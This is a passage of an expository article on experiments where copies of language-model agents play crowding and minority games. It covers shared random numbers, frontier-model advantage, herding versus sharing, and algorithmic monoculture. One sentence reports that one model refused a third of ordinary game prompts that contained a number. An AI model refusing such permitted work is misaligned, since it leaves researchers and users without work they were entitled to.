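Ezaki and colleagues then added a number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without saying what it was for. In one condition all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in another they saw nine different ones. Across all groups, the two conditions used exactly the same prompts. The average number of completed jobs was:

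| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to A when groups shared a number and 158 when they did not, so the gain came entirely from who received which number. In an earlier test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. B made up about 20 per cent of all its choices, close to the equilibrium share of 19 per cent. Haiku ignored the numbers unless the prompt told it how to use them, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

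This test covers a single round with two servers. When Ezaki and colleagues left only six jobs, or allowed a second attempt, Luna and Haiku lost no jobs to crowding on A. The models' response rates also changed between test dates, even with the same prompts.

Warnings about other agents can fail for the same reason. In an earlier route-choice experiment by the same three researchers, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents who received a tip about the roads stayed near equilibrium. When the message also warned that other drivers had the tip, the agents all drew the same conclusion, and their choices stayed fixed in a congested pattern.

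Showing players more of each other's choices can also lower the group's payoff. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, play six games, including a bar problem with room for 70 per cent of the players. They varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see, from none to all. In the bar problem, the group's total payoff tended to fall as agents saw more. Agents imitated the choices they saw in the other five games, but moved away from them in the bar problem, which can create a new crowd if everyone does it. The bar problem was the only congestion game among the six, and the study tested only one model.

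### What a better model is worth

In the experiments above, all players in a group usually had the same model or similar ones. Chong and colleagues asked what happens when some players have a better model than the rest, and how many can have it before it stops being an advantage. They call the players with the stronger model "frontier agents" and the others "secondary agents", and f is the share of frontier agents in the population.

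Suppose that after a given history the secondary agents lean slightly towards one side, say side A. Each of them chooses A with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε measures how exploitable they are. Counting A as +1 and B as −1, their average choice is 2ε. A frontier agent recognises the lean and chooses B with probability q, so its average choice is −(2q − 1). The average net vote per agent, measured towards A, is then

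D = 2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

While D is positive, side A has the majority and the frontier agents win by choosing B. As their share grows, they pull the vote towards B themselves, until the two pulls cancel at

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Beyond this share, B becomes the crowded side. In the experiment ε was 0.039 and q was 0.737, so each secondary agent's pull is 0.078 and each frontier agent's is 0.474. This gives f* = 0.078/0.552, or about 0.14. Among 101 agents, the stronger model would stop being an advantage once about 14 of them had it.

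Above f*, the outcome depends on how the frontier agents treat each other. With about 1,000 agents, half of them frontier, about 230 of the secondary agents choose B on average. If the frontier agents keep to their rule, 368 of them also choose B, and the total of 598 makes B the majority choice. Chong and colleagues call this herding. Each frontier agent then loses 0.474 points a round on average, while each secondary agent gains 0.078. The loss is larger with a more reliable model.

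If the frontier agents could coordinate perfectly, about 270 of them would choose B and 230 would choose A, keeping B just below half. They would gain 0.078 points each on average. Chong and colleagues call this sharing, and the frontier agents' lead over the secondary ones is 2ε/f at any share above f*. This lead does not depend on the reliability q, so once there are enough frontier agents to fill the winning side, a more reliable model does not increase it. The lead shrinks as more players adopt the frontier model.

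### The pilot with eleven agents

Chong and colleagues tested this with 11 players, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the frontier model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the secondary one. In every round, the prompt showed an agent the last three winning sides, its own last three choices and payoffs, and its total score, but not which models the others used. They ran one to three games of 100 rounds for each mixture and analysed the last 50 rounds of each game.

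The table gives the frontier agents' average payoff minus the secondary agents', with the values that herding and sharing predict for 11 players:

| Frontier agents | Share f | Measured | Herding | Sharing | Any shared rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.28 |

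Once there are two frontier agents, the measured values are close to those for herding and far from those for sharing. The lead disappeared at a share of about 0.13, near the predicted 0.14. This agreement is weak evidence, since simulations of games this short give predictions from 0.07 to 0.25. An ε of 0.039 is also barely distinguishable from no lean.

Even the lone frontier agent lost 0.13 points a round, and it was ahead only because the secondary agents lost 0.25. The standard error of its lead was 0.13, larger than the lead. The reversal at six agents is clearer, with values of −0.25 and −0.41 in the two games.

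When all 11 players used the stronger model, each lost an average of 0.40 points a round, compared with 0.246 for coin tossers. The stronger model's groups averaged 3.3 winners a round, compared with 4.1 for coin tossers and a possible maximum of five. When all 11 players used the weaker model, each lost an average of 0.26 points a round, about as much as coin tossers.

The last column of the table tests a rival explanation, that the frontier agents do not detect the crowd's lean but all respond alike to each history. Their rule would then oppose the secondary agents after half the histories and agree with them after the rest. Six such agents would still lose heavily, because six out of 11 agents moving together are the majority whichever side they choose, so any shared rule would produce the reversal.

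The two explanations differ most for a single frontier agent, but the measurement there is too noisy to distinguish them. Chong and colleagues therefore also counted how often frontier agents chose against the option the secondary agents favoured. The rate was 54 per cent, between the 60 per cent that herding predicts and the 50 per cent expected from an unrelated rule. The pilot is fair evidence that frontier agents act alike, but weak evidence that they detect what others are doing.

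### Private random numbers

If the frontier agents lose because they act alike, tossing coins should help. Suppose that each of them replaces its choice by a coin toss with probability r. Its pull on the vote then shrinks to (1 − r)(2q − 1), and side B stays in the minority if r is greater than

r* = 1 − 2ε(1 − f) / ((2q − 1)f)

With the pilot's values, r* is 26 per cent at a share of 0.18, 56 per cent at 0.27 and 86 per cent at 0.55. A fixed rate of coin tossing only moves the reversal to a larger share. To avoid the reversal entirely, agents must toss coins more often as more of them adopt the model, just as losers who switch sides must adjust their switching probability to the size of the population.

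Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number each round, which the agent could use or ignore. The correlation between frontier agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in games with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 in games with six, but it hardly changed in games with three. The frontier agents did not regain their lead, which was −0.04 in games with one or two of them, +0.03 with three and −0.24 with six. The figure for six comes from a single game.

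One reason is that few agents used the number to randomise their choice. Frontier agents' choices matched the simplest rule, to choose A when the number is below one half, in 58 per cent of cases, where chance would give about 50. This suggests that about one choice in six followed the rule. The test also changed both groups at once, because the secondary agents received numbers too, and a population of only secondary agents split more evenly with them, with a volatility of 0.67. Numbers worked better for Sol, whose agents in the server experiment had a reason to send a particular share of requests to B and used their numbers to send roughly that share.

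### Why copies choose alike

Agents can choose independently in each round and still be correlated over many rounds. If all copies of a model choose A with probability 0.74 after one history and B with probability 0.74 after another, they shift together whenever the history changes. They behave like a large crowd with too small an anticrowd. The correlation between the 11 frontier agents was 0.16, so the variance formula of Mori and Johnson gives a volatility of 1 + 10·0.16 = 2.6, close to the measured 2.59. With 101 agents, the same correlation would give a volatility of 17.

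Copies of a model also find it hard to differ in one-round games. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and a group of people to name, for example, a letter or a city. When matching another player earned a reward, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72 per cent of the time, and two people did so 31 per cent of the time. When differing earned the reward, copies still matched 27 per cent of the time and people 4 per cent.

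The models often wrote, correctly, that they should name something obscure, but this doesn't help when copies of a model settle on the same obscure answer. Pairs of different models agreed less often, as did models given the personal characteristics of human participants. Agreement also fell when models had to list many answers and pick one at random, and when Ballestero and colleagues made the generated text more random, but people were still better at giving different answers.

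Knowing that the other players are copies of itself does not guarantee that a model will play well. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that they were playing against themselves without communication. Two frontier models did better than a Nash equilibrium in two-player games, but performance fell substantially in teams of four or more.

Mixing models from different companies may help less as models improve. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), more capable models made more correlated trades. When the traders shared misleading information, prices were less stable than in markets with only uninformed random traders.

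### Which agents changed after losing

Only Johnson's learners adjusted a lasting strategy, and a program outside the language model made the adjustments. Takata and colleagues' agents often moved when the bar became uncomfortable, but they were reacting to conditions at that moment. In the games of Mori and Johnson, no type of agent approached the steady rate C/N, even after 100 rounds of feedback.

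The most direct switch after a loss occurred in the server experiment, in a version where A worked from the start. All 16 copies of Luna first chose A, which served six. The ten that failed saw how crowded A had been and all moved to B, which could serve only two, leaving A unused. The remaining eight then all went back to A. This is switching after a loss with probability 1, and it overshoots as the simple agents do. When Ezaki and colleagues hid the request counts, most of the rejected agents tried A again and the group finished sooner.

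In the minority game of Chong and colleagues, agents could see their recent losses and total score, but their average payoffs did not consistently improve from the first half of the analysed rounds to the second. Chong and colleagues suggested that agents might do better if they randomised according to their own recent losses, but did not test this. Agents on the crowded side would then choose at random most often, without needing to know how many others use the same model.
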